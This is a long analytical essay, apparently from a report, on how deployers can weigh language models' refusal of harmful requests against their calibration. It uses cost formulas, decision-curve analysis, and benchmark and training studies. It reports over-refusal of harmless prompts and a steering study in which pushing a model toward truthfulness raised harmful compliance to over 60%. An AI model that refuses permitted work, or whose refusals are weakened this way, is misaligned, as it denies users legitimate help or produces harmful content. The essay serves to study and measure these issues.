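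NIST's newer guidance covers language models directly, but it is mostly about how to test them, so a deployer could follow all of it and still not know whether to choose Model A or Model B. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft, called AI 800-2, in January 2026, and its intended readers include deployers. Under the draft, evaluators should state what they want to measure and how they will use the result, report uncertainty, and say when a benchmark is only a proxy (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*).

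The draft also doesn't cover asking a model for its confidence, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by researchers who had tested 14 leading models. Evaluators who did only what the draft recommends would therefore have no calibration figure to publish. The researchers want separate scores for consistency, robustness, predictability (which includes calibration) and safety, so that deployers can judge whether a model fits their own use. They note that an agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone.

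In August 2026 NIST released another draft, AI 200-2, that goes further toward the deployer's view. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), it gives organizations a method for building their own evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests.

### Moderation models that trade places

Yibo Hu's *Safety-Flag* (2026) uses tests in which every model judged the same items to argue for choosing models by deployment. The models acted as content moderators, deciding whether to flag each text as unsafe. Hu took about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful, and used the probability a model gave to its decision as its confidence. The miss rate is only a loose counterpart of harmful compliance, because missing a harmful post differs from helping with a harmful request.

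The table gives results for the six general-purpose models. Calibration error is the mean absolute version. The last two columns show how often the model's decisions are wrong if it decides every case, and if people take over the half in which it is least confident.

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | Calibration error | Wrong, no review | Wrong, half reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
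| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 12.6 points | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 16.8 points | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 19.5 points | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 19.7 points | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 12.7 points | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 36.8 points | 46.4% | 33.2% |

A buyer could rule out Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, since Qwen2.5-32B beats the first in every column and Gemma-2-9B beats the second. Choosing between Gemma and OLMo involves a trade-off. OLMo is better calibrated, but it misses more than half of the harmful items, while Gemma misses about one in thirteen. Gemma is also easier to supervise, despite its worse calibration. Having humans review the half of its decisions each model is least confident in cuts Gemma's error rate by about 50% and OLMo's by less than 25%, because OLMo's confidence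 is worse at separating its right decisions from its wrong ones.

Hu compares the models' costs with a simple formula:

cost per item = (1 − π) × false alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

Here π is the share of items that are harmful, and λ is the number of false alarms that would be as bad as one miss. The next table applies the formula to three settings and gives the errors per 100 items as an equivalent number of false alarms.

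| Setting | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% harmful, a miss costs the same as a false alarm | 10 | 19 | 27 |
| 50% harmful, a miss costs the same as a false alarm | 32 | 14 | 17 |
| 50% harmful, a miss costs ten times as much | 275 | 53 | 51 |

Each model has the lowest weighted error in one setting. OLMo does well when harmful content is rare because it seldom raises a false alarm and there is little for it to miss.

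However, OLMo's win depends on which models are compared. Hu also ran OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini on the same items for reference but left it out of the cost comparison. It flags 5.7% of harmless items and misses 24.9% of harmful ones, so both error rates in the formula are lower than OLMo's. Its cost in the first setting would be about 6. If it were included, the best model would still change from one setting to another, but OLMo would never be the best.

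The error rates also depend on which letters stand for "flag" and "do not flag". When Hu swapped the letters on three of the benchmarks, OLMo and Gemma traded error patterns on two of them. On WildGuard, for example, OLMo's miss rate fell from 33% to 9% and Gemma's rose from 12% to 30%. A deployer who relied on the published figures but assigned the letters the other way round could easily pick the wrong model. Rewording the instructions made much less difference. In 11 of 12 such tests, the model kept its tendency to flag too much or too little.

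Hu's formula has no term for calibration, so the models change rank because they make different kinds of error, not because one's confidence is more accurate. *Safety-Flag* is good evidence that the best model depends on the use, but a deployer who wants to weigh refusal against calibration needs a formula that includes both.

### Expected cost for Models A and B

The method starts by discarding dominated models, which removes neither Model A nor Model B. For each model that remains, the deployer calculates

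expected cost per request = h(1 − r)Cₕ + (1 − h)(uCₑ + vCᵥ)

- h is the share of requests that are harmful, r is the refusal rate, and Cₕ is the cost of a harmful reply.
- u is the share of answers that are unflagged errors, and Cₑ is the cost of one.
- v is the share of answers that the model flags for review, and Cᵥ is the cost of checking one.

The part before the plus sign is the cost of misuse, again assuming that every harmful request the model doesn't refuse produces harmful content. The rest is the cost of honest use. A full version would also have a term for over-refusal, but Models A and B have the same over-refusal rate, so it wouldn't affect the choice.

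Model A has r = 0.97 and u = 0.20, and its v is 0 because it never flags anything. Model B has r = 0.88, u = 0.05 and v = 0.30. The calculation assumes that a check always catches an error the model has flagged.

The costs in the following two examples are hypothetical. In the first, a clinic's staff use the model to answer medical questions, and one request in 10,000 is harmful. A harmful reply costs 10,000 units, an unflagged error costs 100 and a check costs 5. In the second, the model runs a public chatbot, and one request in 100 is harmful. A harmful reply again costs 10,000 units, but an unflagged error costs only 1 because most of the questions are casual, and checking costs the company nothing because users do it themselves.

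| Cost per 100,000 requests | Clinic, Model A | Clinic, Model B | Chatbot, Model A | Chatbot, Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 3,000 | 12,000 | 300,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Unflagged errors | 1,999,800 | 499,950 | 19,800 | 4,950 |
| Checks | 0 | 149,985 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | about 2.0 million | about 0.66 million | about 0.32 million | about 1.2 million |

Model B's errors cost the clinic a third as much as Model A's, but they cost the chatbot company almost four times as much, because the two deployments weight the errors differently. The clinic's weight on the unflagged error rate is about 100 times its weight on the harmful reply rate. For the chatbot company it is about a hundredth, so an index with fixed weights can't be right for both.

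The clinic's result depends on staff checking only the answers the model flags. If they had time to check every answer at 5 units each, they should, since one answer in five is wrong and an error costs 100. Model A would then cost about 0.50 million and Model B about 0.51 million, with Model A slightly cheaper because it refuses more.

Calibration matters to the clinic if its staff can't check every answer. Suppose they can manage only 30,000 checks. With Model A, they would have to choose answers at random and catch about 6,000 errors, for a total cost of about 1.55 million. With Model B, they would check the flagged answers and catch about 15,000 errors, for the original total of 0.66 million. Even without a limit on staff time, Model B is the better choice if a check costs between about 7 and 50 units. Below that range, checking every answer is worthwhile, and above it, checking even the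 flagged answers isn't.

Setting the two models' costs against each other gives the point at which the choice changes. Model A is cheaper when

0.03hCₕ + (1 − h) × 0.20Cₑ < 0.12hCₕ + (1 − h)(0.05Cₑ + 0.30Cᵥ)

Collecting the harmful replies on one side and everything else on the other gives

0.09hCₕ > (1 − h)(0.15Cₑ − 0.30Cᵥ)

The left side is what Model A saves by refusing nine more harmful requests in every hundred. The right side is what Model B saves by flagging 15 more errors in every hundred answers, minus the cost of 30 checks. Catching each error takes two checks, so the right side is negative if a check costs more than half as much as an error. In that case, Model A is the better choice no matter how rare harmful requests are.

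Neither worked case is close to this line, so a deployer can be quite wrong about its costs and still choose correctly. The clinic would prefer Model A only if a harmful reply cost about 1.5 million units instead of 10,000, or if about 1.5% of requests were harmful. The chatbot company would prefer Model B only if an unflagged error cost about 61 units instead of 1.

### Decision curves in medicine

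Doctors have long had to choose between tests that make different errors. A test that misses few cancers may send many healthy people for needless biopsies. In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin (2006) proposed a way to compare such tests by their consequences, with only the data researchers used to evaluate them.

It starts from a threshold probability, the lowest chance of disease at which a doctor would act. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. The threshold is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, so this doctor considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as a needless biopsy. The value of a test is then

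net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

Sensitivity is the share of cancers the test finds, specificity is the share of healthy people it clears, and w is the odds at the threshold the doctor has chosen, here 1/9. The formula subtracts the needless biopsies, each weighted by w, from the cancers found.

In the guide's hypothetical study, 10% of the men have a dangerous cancer, and a test finds 40% of these cancers and clears 90% of the other men. At a 10% threshold, the test's net benefit is 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03, equivalent to finding three cancers per 100 men with no needless biopsies. Doing a biopsy on every man has a net benefit of zero. At a 5% threshold, w is 1/19, and doing a biopsy on every man has the higher net benefit, about 0.053 compared with 0.035 for the test. A patient who is very worried about cancer would do better to skip the test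 and have the biopsy.

A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, so doctors don't have to agree on one. If a test has the highest net benefit at every threshold a reasonable person might choose, they can recommend it without settling how bad a missed cancer is. Hu's cost formula for moderators ranks any set of models in the same order as net benefit if λ is set to 1/w.

Net benefit can also handle a conflict much like the one between calibration and the ability to sort answers. Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023), in a later paper also titled *Decision curve analysis*, describe two models for predicting prostate cancer. One was better at telling patients with cancer from those without (an AUROC of 0.67 against 0.61), but its probabilities were somewhat miscalibrated. A doctor couldn't choose between the models from those two facts alone. The decision curves showed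 that neither model was better than doing a biopsy on every man in the group, except for men who would have a biopsy only if their risk of cancer was at least 30%. Few would accept that much risk without a biopsy, so the conflict between the two measures hardly mattered.

The same paper argues that someone who has to choose now should take the option with the best expected result, even if the difference could be due to chance. Uncertainty is a reason to collect more data for the next decision. This is sensible advice for a deployer who must pick a model this week, provided the calculation includes all the important costs.

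### Guessing the cost of a disaster

Critics doubt that anyone can estimate the important costs. Even in medicine, *Decision curve analysis revisited* (the paper on overall net benefit) describes the ratio between costs as typically subjective, and *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of breast radiotherapy, says the costs are impossible to measure in most applications. Doctors have at least seen many biopsies and many cancers, but nobody has a record of epidemics started with a chatbot's help from which to calculate an average cost.

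However, Cₕ is an average, and rare disasters can make up nearly all of it. Suppose one harmful reply in a million leads to an attack that costs 10 billion units. Such attacks add 10,000 units to the average cost of a harmful reply, which is the entire figure used for the clinic. If the true chance is one in 5,000, they add 2 million, and the clinic should switch to Model A. A deployer could not learn from any refusal test which of these chances is closer to the truth.

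Supporters reply that a deployer can try a range of costs, as a decision curve does, and see whether the choice of model changes. The table shows how many times worse than an unflagged error a harmful reply must be for Model A to be the better choice. It assumes that staff check only flagged answers and that a check costs 5% as much as an error.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Model A wins if a harmful reply is worse than an unflagged error by more than |
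|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 15,000 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,500 times |
| 1 in 100 | about 150 times |
| 1 in 10 | about 14 times |

Suppose a deployer thinks the true figure is between 1,000 and 100,000. If one request in 100 is harmful, Model A is the better choice across the whole range, so the uncertainty doesn't matter. If one in 10,000 is harmful, the better choice depends on where in the range the figure falls, and the deployer can't settle that by calculation. Ranges therefore help with many deployments, though not those where misuse is very rare but possibly catastrophic, which are the ones critics worry about most.

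An average also treats one disaster as equal to many small mistakes. The Princeton researchers note that in safety-critical engineering, a system with rare catastrophic failures may be less acceptable than one that fails more often but harmlessly. A deployer could account for this by raising Cₕ, but Cₕ would then include a judgment about risk when it was meant to measure only harm.

### Harm to people outside the deployment

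Even a deployer who knew all the costs might not count them all, because most of Cₕ falls on outsiders.

In the chatbot case, suppose the company expects to pay for only 1% of the harm from harmful replies, through lawsuits and lost business, but bears the full cost of ordinary errors because annoyed users leave. A harmful reply then costs it 100 units instead of 10,000. Per 100,000 requests, Model A costs the company 22,800 units and Model B 16,950, so it chooses Model B. Its calculation is correct but leaves out other people's losses. With those included, Model B is still the worse choice for society, by almost 0.9 million units.

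The usual reply is that if courts held the company liable for the harm its model helped to cause, its costs would match everyone else's and the formula would identify the right model. In this example, the match wouldn't have to be very close, because the company would choose Model A if it expected to pay for more than about 1.7% of the harm.

Liability works best for harms of moderate size that someone can trace to a particular reply. A victim may never learn that the attacker used a chatbot, and a company can't pay out more than it owns. If an attack cost a hundred times what the company was worth, the threat of a lawsuit would make the company account for at most 1% of the damage. Liability is therefore weakest for the rare disasters that make Cₕ hard to estimate.

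For severe harms, many supporters of the deployer's view would accept a safety gate set by someone else, such as a regulator or the model's developer. That fits NIST's advice to put risks of death and serious injury first. It also makes the remaining costs easier to estimate, because the deployer no longer has to estimate the cost of an epidemic. If both models passed the gate and the milder harmful replies cost 100 units each on average, the chatbot company would choose Model B, and this time society would have no reason to object. Model A's advantage in this example therefore comes almost entirely from the cost of severe harms.

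### Values without a common scale

A more philosophical objection is that no number of wasted hours or wrong invoices is equivalent to a death, so the formula uses one scale for harms that have no common measure. Philosophers call such values incommensurable.

Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, has argued that two things can be comparable even if they lack a common unit, though people often assume otherwise. Nobody can measure creativity in units, but almost anyone can see that Mozart was more creative than a poor painter. Similarly, a clinic can see that one extra vague reply about lock-picking is better than a thousand wrong doses without knowing exactly how many vague replies are as bad as one wrong dose.

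Close cases are harder. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Chang argues that two options can be comparable, or "on a par", even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. One sign of parity is that slightly improving one option doesn't make it better than the other. Suppose a deployer has thought carefully about Models A and B and finds neither better. Model A's developer then raises its refusal rate from 97% to 97.1%. If the two models had been equally good, this improvement would make Model A better. Many people would still say that neither is better, which suggests that the models weren't equally good.

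An expected-cost formula with a single figure for each cost can't represent the judgment that neither model is better and that they aren't equally good either. It always gives one model a lower expected cost or makes the two exactly equal, and if they are equal, any small improvement to one makes it the better choice. Some philosophers reply that one model really is better and the deployer doesn't know which.

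A range of costs can represent the judgment under either interpretation. For the deployer who puts the cost ratio between 1,000 and 100,000 and expects one harmful request in 10,000, raising Model A's refusal rate to 97.1% moves the tipping point from about 15,000 to about 14,800. That is still well inside the range, so neither model becomes clearly better. The next step depends on the interpretation. A deployer who merely lacks information should look for more, for instance by counting harmful requests in a trial. If the models are truly on a par, more data won't help. Chang suggests that in such cases people can commit themselves to one option and so give themselves a reason to prefer it. A hospital might gain a reason that the cost figures didn't supply by committing itself to never being the source of a dangerous reply, and a research library by committing itself to never misleading a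 reader.

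## Whether refusal and calibration are separate properties, and whether training one harms the other

The hospital and the research library have to decide which property they value more only if refusal and calibration are separate. If both were imperfect measures of one underlying quality, the conflict between Model A's better refusal rate and Model B's better calibration would be noise, like the disagreement between two thermometers in the same room. The right response would then be to average the two measurements. When two measurements have independent errors of the same typical size, their average has a typical error about 29% smaller than that of either one.

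If refusal and calibration are separate properties, more testing won't remove the conflict between the rankings, and someone has to decide how much each property counts. Training a model to do better on one may also make it worse on the other. If so, developers would struggle to make a model that was good at both, and buyers would keep having to choose between pairs like Model A and Model B.

### What eight safety benchmarks have in common

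In August 2026, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues published the largest statistical study of what safety tests measure. They gave 192 chat models 5,255 items from eight benchmarks and kept the 5,067 that could be used to distinguish between models. Five of the benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests. Of the others, OR-Bench-Hard tests over-refusal, Health-ORSC tests what the researchers call contextual harm, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

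Their method, item response theory, comes from the design of exams. Instead of counting how many items a model passes, it estimates a hidden ability from which items the model passes:

P(model passes item) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, and b and a are the item's difficulty and discrimination. Discrimination is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 88% on an item with a discrimination of 2, but only 62% on one with a discrimination of 0.5. "Passing" usually means refusing a harmful request, answering a harmless one, or giving a true answer on TruthfulQA.

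The researchers fitted this formula to each benchmark separately, so each model got eight ability scores. They then applied factor analysis to the 134 models that had a valid score on every item. This method looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain why the eight scores rise and fall together.

One factor explained 47% of the variance in the scores, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. If safety were a single quality, one factor should have done nearly all the work. A standard index of fit, for which 0.95 is the usual minimum, was 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three. The researchers named the three factors after the tests that went together:

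- **Refusal strictness.** HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark (AHB), all tests of refusing harmful requests, are at one end. OR-Bench-Hard is at the other.
- **Truthfulness.** This factor combines TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer.
- **Contextual harm.** This one combines AdvBench with Health-ORSC.

Strictness has a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm but 0.01 with truthfulness, so a model's strictness is almost no help in predicting its truthfulness.

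This is good evidence that safety isn't a single quality, but it isn't evidence about calibration, which the researchers never tested. TruthfulQA scores a model's answers without measuring its confidence in them. Models A and B would get the same truthfulness score on a test of this kind, despite their very different calibration errors.

The truthfulness factor also unexpectedly groups Do-Not-Answer, a test of refusing harmful requests, with a test of misconceptions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the factor names as summaries of which tests go together, and they say in their plain-language account that the names could use more validation. They are confident that at least two factors exist but less certain about the third.

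A refusal test can still be related to a test of truth, despite the 0.01 result. Models that did better on AHB tended to do worse on TruthfulQA, with a correlation of −0.56. The 0.01 is also imprecise. If it were an ordinary correlation across 134 models, the true value could lie anywhere from about −0.16 to 0.18. The real range is probably wider because many of the models are closely related, with 36 of the 192 made by Alibaba alone.

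*BenchMIRT* (2026), a study from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, also found more than one dimension, using 100 open-weight models, 16 benchmarks and more than 34,000 questions. The researchers didn't tell the program which benchmarks were about safety, but it still separated safety from general reasoning. XSTest, which mixes harmful and harmless prompts, was split between the two. In another test, WildJailbreak, the harmful prompts were grouped with safety and the harmless ones with reasoning, which suggests that avoiding over-refusal depends partly on understanding the request.

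All of these models came out by March 2025, and Ai2 didn't test calibration either. Scores on the reasoning dimension can't substitute for a calibration test, since Ren and colleagues found that calibration error is only weakly related to accuracy.

### Studies that come close to comparing the two

No published study appears to report how refusal of harmful requests correlates with calibration error across models. The Center for AI Safety tests both on the same models for its Risk Index, but at launch it announced only overall averages and ranks.

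*ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports calibration results and refusal rates for each model, but its refusal rates are a poor guide to how the two properties are related, because it counts as a refusal any reply that it can't read as a choice from A to D. Most of these replies came from questions that asked the model to look up words in a text, and the usual reason was copyright. Anthropic's models and Google's Gemini 3 series almost never refused in this sense and lowered their stated confidence instead. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best calibrated. Anthropic trains its models heavily for safety, so such training doesn't seem to rule out good calibration relative to other models. Even so, Claude Opus 4.6 has a calibration error of 46 points on Humanity's Last Exam.

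*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) measures how well calibrated models are about their own refusals. Models predicted whether they would refuse a request and gave a confidence level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a calibration error of 1.7 points and GPT-5.2 had 9.5. GPT-5.2 gave its highest confidence level for 80% of its wrong predictions. The older Claude Sonnet 4 was wrong more often about "likely harmful" requests (20.7%) than about borderline ones (9.0%), perhaps because it usually refused the harmful ones but occasionally complied. A model that predicts its own refusals well can still refuse the wrong requests or be badly overconfident when answering questions about history.

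The five current models compared in the first section have nearly opposite rankings on harm score and hallucination rate. Five models from three companies are too few to establish that this reflects a trade-off, and hallucination rate is only a proxy for calibration. Clearly distinguishing a correlation of 0.3 from zero would take more than 40 models.

### Refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones

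Even on refusal alone, two results seem to contradict each other. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models that refuse more harmful requests answer fewer harmless ones, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. But Al Hasan and Biswas audited 21 open-weight models and found almost no relation between how often a model refuses harmless requests and how often it complies with harmful ones.

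Much of the difference probably comes from what they counted, since a model can answer a harmful request without giving harmful content. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on ordinary instructions complied with harmful requests more often than they produced harmful content. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) likewise concludes that averages of unsafe content and of refusals "measure different properties".

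A few unusual models can also determine the audit's result. Several models had almost no harmful compliance on OR-Bench, including Falcon-3-7B, which never gave harmful content but declined 9.47% of harmless prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas report OR-Bench figures for five models, and the correlation between the two rates is −0.04. Without Airavata, the Indian model that did badly on both measures, it is −0.60, much closer to what the larger study would suggest. Four models are too few to prove anything, but the change shows how much a near-zero correlation can depend on one model.

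Other evidence supports a link between the two kinds of refusal. *SSP-Bench* (2026) describes a single axis from refusing to complying and attributes it to surface features that harmful and harmless prompts share. In that test, Claude 3.5 refused about 32% of harmless prompts, whether the prompts were fixed or newly generated.

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), training an 8-billion-parameter model on adversarial prompts cut the success rate of attacks from 11.5% to between 2% and 3%. It also raised refusals of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks from about 21% to between 74% and 84%. A control model with the same amount of training changed far less, so the adversarial data caused both effects.

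The two findings can therefore both be true. Making a model stricter tends to increase both kinds of refusal, but the harm a model does also depends on what it writes when it doesn't refuse.

### What training does to calibration

Broadly, developers make a chatbot by training a base model to predict text, then using post-training to turn it into an assistant that follows instructions, holds a conversation and refuses some requests. Base models are often well calibrated, but post-training tends to make their calibration worse.

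Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models with their finished versions on 22,267 factual questions. Their measure of confidence was the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the T tokens of its answer:

confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)

The calibration error is the mean absolute version. The table also counts unflagged errors, defined here as wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence.

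| Model | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, finished | Unflagged errors, base | Unflagged errors, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 9.7 points | 37.8 points | 97 | 1,366 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.8 points | 26.2 points | 38 | 596 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.2 points | 40.0 points | 50 | 1,768 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1.7 points | 26.4 points | 56 | 560 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.6 points | 37.1 points | 104 | 2,061 |

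Mistral-Nemo-12B had the largest relative rise in calibration error, from 0.017 to 0.264 on the paper's scale. Unflagged errors rose at least tenfold in every model.

Both the main results and a separate breakdown by dataset show that finished models are much worse calibrated than base models. The size of the increase in calibration error is less certain, because the two sets of accuracy figures can't both be right. In the main results, finished models were less accurate than base models. Mistral-Nemo-12B's accuracy fell from 57.7% to 47.6%, which by itself would account for roughly 10 of the 25 points of added calibration error. In the breakdown, the finished models covered were more accurate than their base versions.

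The chat template, the standard formatting that marks who is speaking, might also make a model more confident. To test this, Huang and colleagues put the questions to three finished models without it. Mistral-7B made 864 unflagged errors without the template and 1,630 with it, while its base version made 63. LLaMA-3-8B made 108 without it and 637 with it, while its base version made 18. The researchers conclude that changes to the model itself cause most of the problem, but their counts don't really support that. Removing the template eliminated about half of the increase over the base version in Mistral-7B, two-thirds in Qwen3-8B and 85% in LLaMA-3-8B.

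*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) also separated the two causes and found a much smaller effect from the template. The study tested six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on multiple-choice questions, using the probability a model gave each option as its confidence in that option. Calibration error averaged 6.2 points for the base models, 19.3 for the post-trained models without the template and 22.0 with it. Accuracy rose by nearly 5 points over the same steps, so post-training made the models more knowledgeable but worse calibrated.

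The loss in calibration varied widely, with Llama 3.1 70B losing about 5 points and Gemma 3 4B losing 36. In each of the three families, the larger model lost roughly half as much as the smaller one. Severe damage is therefore not inevitable, and the largest commercial models may lose less than small open ones.

Users don't see token probabilities, so Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models to state a percentage for each of the four options. Three of the options were wrong, which makes this a harsh test of overconfidence. The average error was 39 points for base models and 61 for finished models with the template.

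They also found what they call an ownership bias, in which a model assigns higher confidence to an answer when the conversation presents it as the model's own rather than the user's. The average difference was 16 to 27 points, depending on how the researchers asked. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 8 to 22 points.

### Whether safety training is to blame

Neither comparison shows that teaching a model to refuse causes overconfidence, because developers also teach a base model to follow instructions, write in a style people like and solve problems before it is finished. Huang and colleagues got closer to an answer by testing Tülu 3, a version of LLaMA-3.1-8B whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training.

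| Stage | Right, with at least 95% confidence | Wrong, with at least 95% confidence | Share of these confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| After imitating example answers | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After learning from preferences between answers | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| After rewards for answers a program can check | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Answers given with 95% confidence should be wrong at most 5% of the time. The base model meets that standard, but none of the later stages do. Unflagged errors rose by 37% in the final stage, even though that stage rewards only answers that a program can verify, which has little to do with refusing harmful requests.

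Zephyr is further evidence that a model can become overconfident without a training stage devoted to refusal. Its developers trained the base model, Mistral-7B, on general conversations and then on general preferences between answers. Unflagged errors rose from 186 in Mistral-7B to 655 in Zephyr.

Learning from preferences has a feature that could explain this. In the common method, direct preference optimization, the model sees a preferred answer and a rejected one, and training minimizes

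loss = −ln[1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))]

where Δ measures how far training has moved the model toward the preferred answer and away from the rejected one, and β is a fixed setting. The loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so there is always some pressure to widen the gap. If the model doesn't know which answer is true, it can still reduce the loss by becoming surer. When Huang and colleagues gave Mistral-7B ten rounds of this training, its calibration error rose from 28.2 points after the first round to 41.0 after the last.

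Refusal training could still add to the damage. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of cultural knowledge in 26 models, found that post-training made models refuse more questions but didn't lower their accuracy on the questions they still answered. That is somewhat reassuring, but the study didn't measure confidence, so it doesn't show whether refusal training harms calibration.

Researchers could test whether safety training harms calibration by training two copies of a base model on the same instructions, adding harmful requests with refusals to one copy's training data, and comparing the copies' calibration errors. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* used a similar control to study over-refusal, so the experiment is practical. Until someone runs it, we can fairly conclude that post-training in general harms calibration, but we don't know how much of that harm is due to safety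 training.

A study that pooled base models with finished ones would show a strong conflict between refusal and calibration, because base models refuse very little and are well calibrated, while finished models refuse more and are worse calibrated. That result could mislead buyers, who choose among finished models, where the conflict might not exist.

### When reducing false answers weakens refusal

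Some evidence shows a direct trade-off between refusal and truthfulness, which is related to calibration. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) took two existing methods for making a model more truthful and applied them to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both methods made the model more truthful but also made it give harmful content more often.

To find a simpler version of the effect, the researchers then trained a small add-on on wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions, which gave them a "hallucination direction" in the model's internal activity. Pushing the activity the opposite way should make the model more truthful. The table shows what happened as they pushed harder, with compliance measured on two sets of harmful prompts.

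| Strength of push toward truthfulness | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Harmful compliance, AdvBench | Harmful compliance, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

The trade-off between accuracy and refusal varies with strength. At strength 2, the model gained 1.2 points of accuracy and gave slightly more harmful replies. At strength 3, it gained 5.8 points, but its refusals had started to fall sharply. A developer who needed only a slight improvement might hardly notice the trade-off.

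To explain the effect, Mahmoud and colleagues examined the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between different parts of a text. They switched off one head at a time and calculated

influence = fall in log-probability of the wrong answer − fall in log-probability of the right answer

A positive result means that the head had been supporting the wrong answer. The same method, with refusals and harmful replies in place of right and wrong answers, identified the heads that support refusal. Many heads appeared on both lists, so quieting them to reduce false answers also weakened refusal. Disabling the effect of the 20 heads with the most overlap made the model give harmful content far more often. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because disrupting any 20 heads might do some damage.

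Their remedy separates the two functions inside the shared heads. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into many simpler features, picks out the features tied to refusal. During later training, the method removes from each update g the part that would change those features:

protected update = g − (part of g that lies along the refusal features)

The researchers tested this while fine-tuning the model on harmless common-sense questions. Ordinary fine-tuning raised compliance with harmful requests on AdvBench from 0.8% to 9.2%, and a lighter method that trains only a small set of added weights raised it to 2.9%. With the refusal features protected, compliance was 0.6%. The protected model's average accuracy on seven tasks was 75.1%, compared with 76.4% for the lighter method and 67.2% before fine-tuning. The paper claims a 19-point gain over ordinary fine-tuning,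 but the individual scores imply a gain of about 6.

The protected model learned from 200 harmful prompts that the ordinary methods didn't use. Two rival methods used the same prompts and did worse, so the prompts don't explain the whole result. The model's score on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA also rose slightly, from 34.8% to 36.5%, so refusal and truthfulness can improve together, at least for small gains.

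This trade-off concerns false answers and needn't extend to calibration. A developer has to change a model's answers to make it more truthful, but may be able to improve its calibration by changing only the confidence attached to them. For example, the developer could lower Model A's stated confidence without changing which requests it refuses.

### What follows for the four views

The case for averaging different properties is weakened the most, because one factor explains less than half of the variance. An index that combines them is therefore not a more precise measure of a single quality called safety, and anyone who uses one has to defend its weights as a judgment about what matters. Averaging several tests of the same property is still sound, and HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, with a correlation of 0.89, are good candidates.

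An average of benchmark scores can look statistically sound and still reward the wrong behavior. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues combined HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard and checked how well 25 well-chosen items could reproduce the resulting ranking. The correlation was 0.79, and it rose to 0.96 when they reversed OR-Bench-Hard so that all three tests rewarded strictness. But the reversed version gives credit for refusing harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would rank first. The resulting average measures strictness very well but is useless for deciding which model to buy.

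The link between the two kinds of refusal gives anyone who would make refusal a condition of deployment another reason to base that condition on the harmful content a model produces rather than on its refusals. Nothing so far suggests that a model that passes will also be well calibrated, so the models that pass still need to be compared on calibration.

People who put calibration first can't assume that a well-calibrated model will also refuse well. Hu and colleagues argue that refusal is itself a matter of calibration. If so, models that are good at one should be good at the other, but nobody has shown this. The training studies do support putting calibration first, because they show that standard methods damage it. The developers' reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed don't include calibration results, so buyers who never ask for good calibration have little reason to expect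 it.

Weighting each kind of failure by how much it matters in a given deployment fits best with treating refusal and calibration as separate properties, because the formula already has separate terms for harmful replies and unflagged errors. But a deployer has to measure both properties on the system it will run. A clinic that fine-tuned its model on harmless medical questions could weaken the model's refusals, and changing the chat template could alter the confidence levels its staff rely on.

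## How much of a ranking difference comes from the test itself

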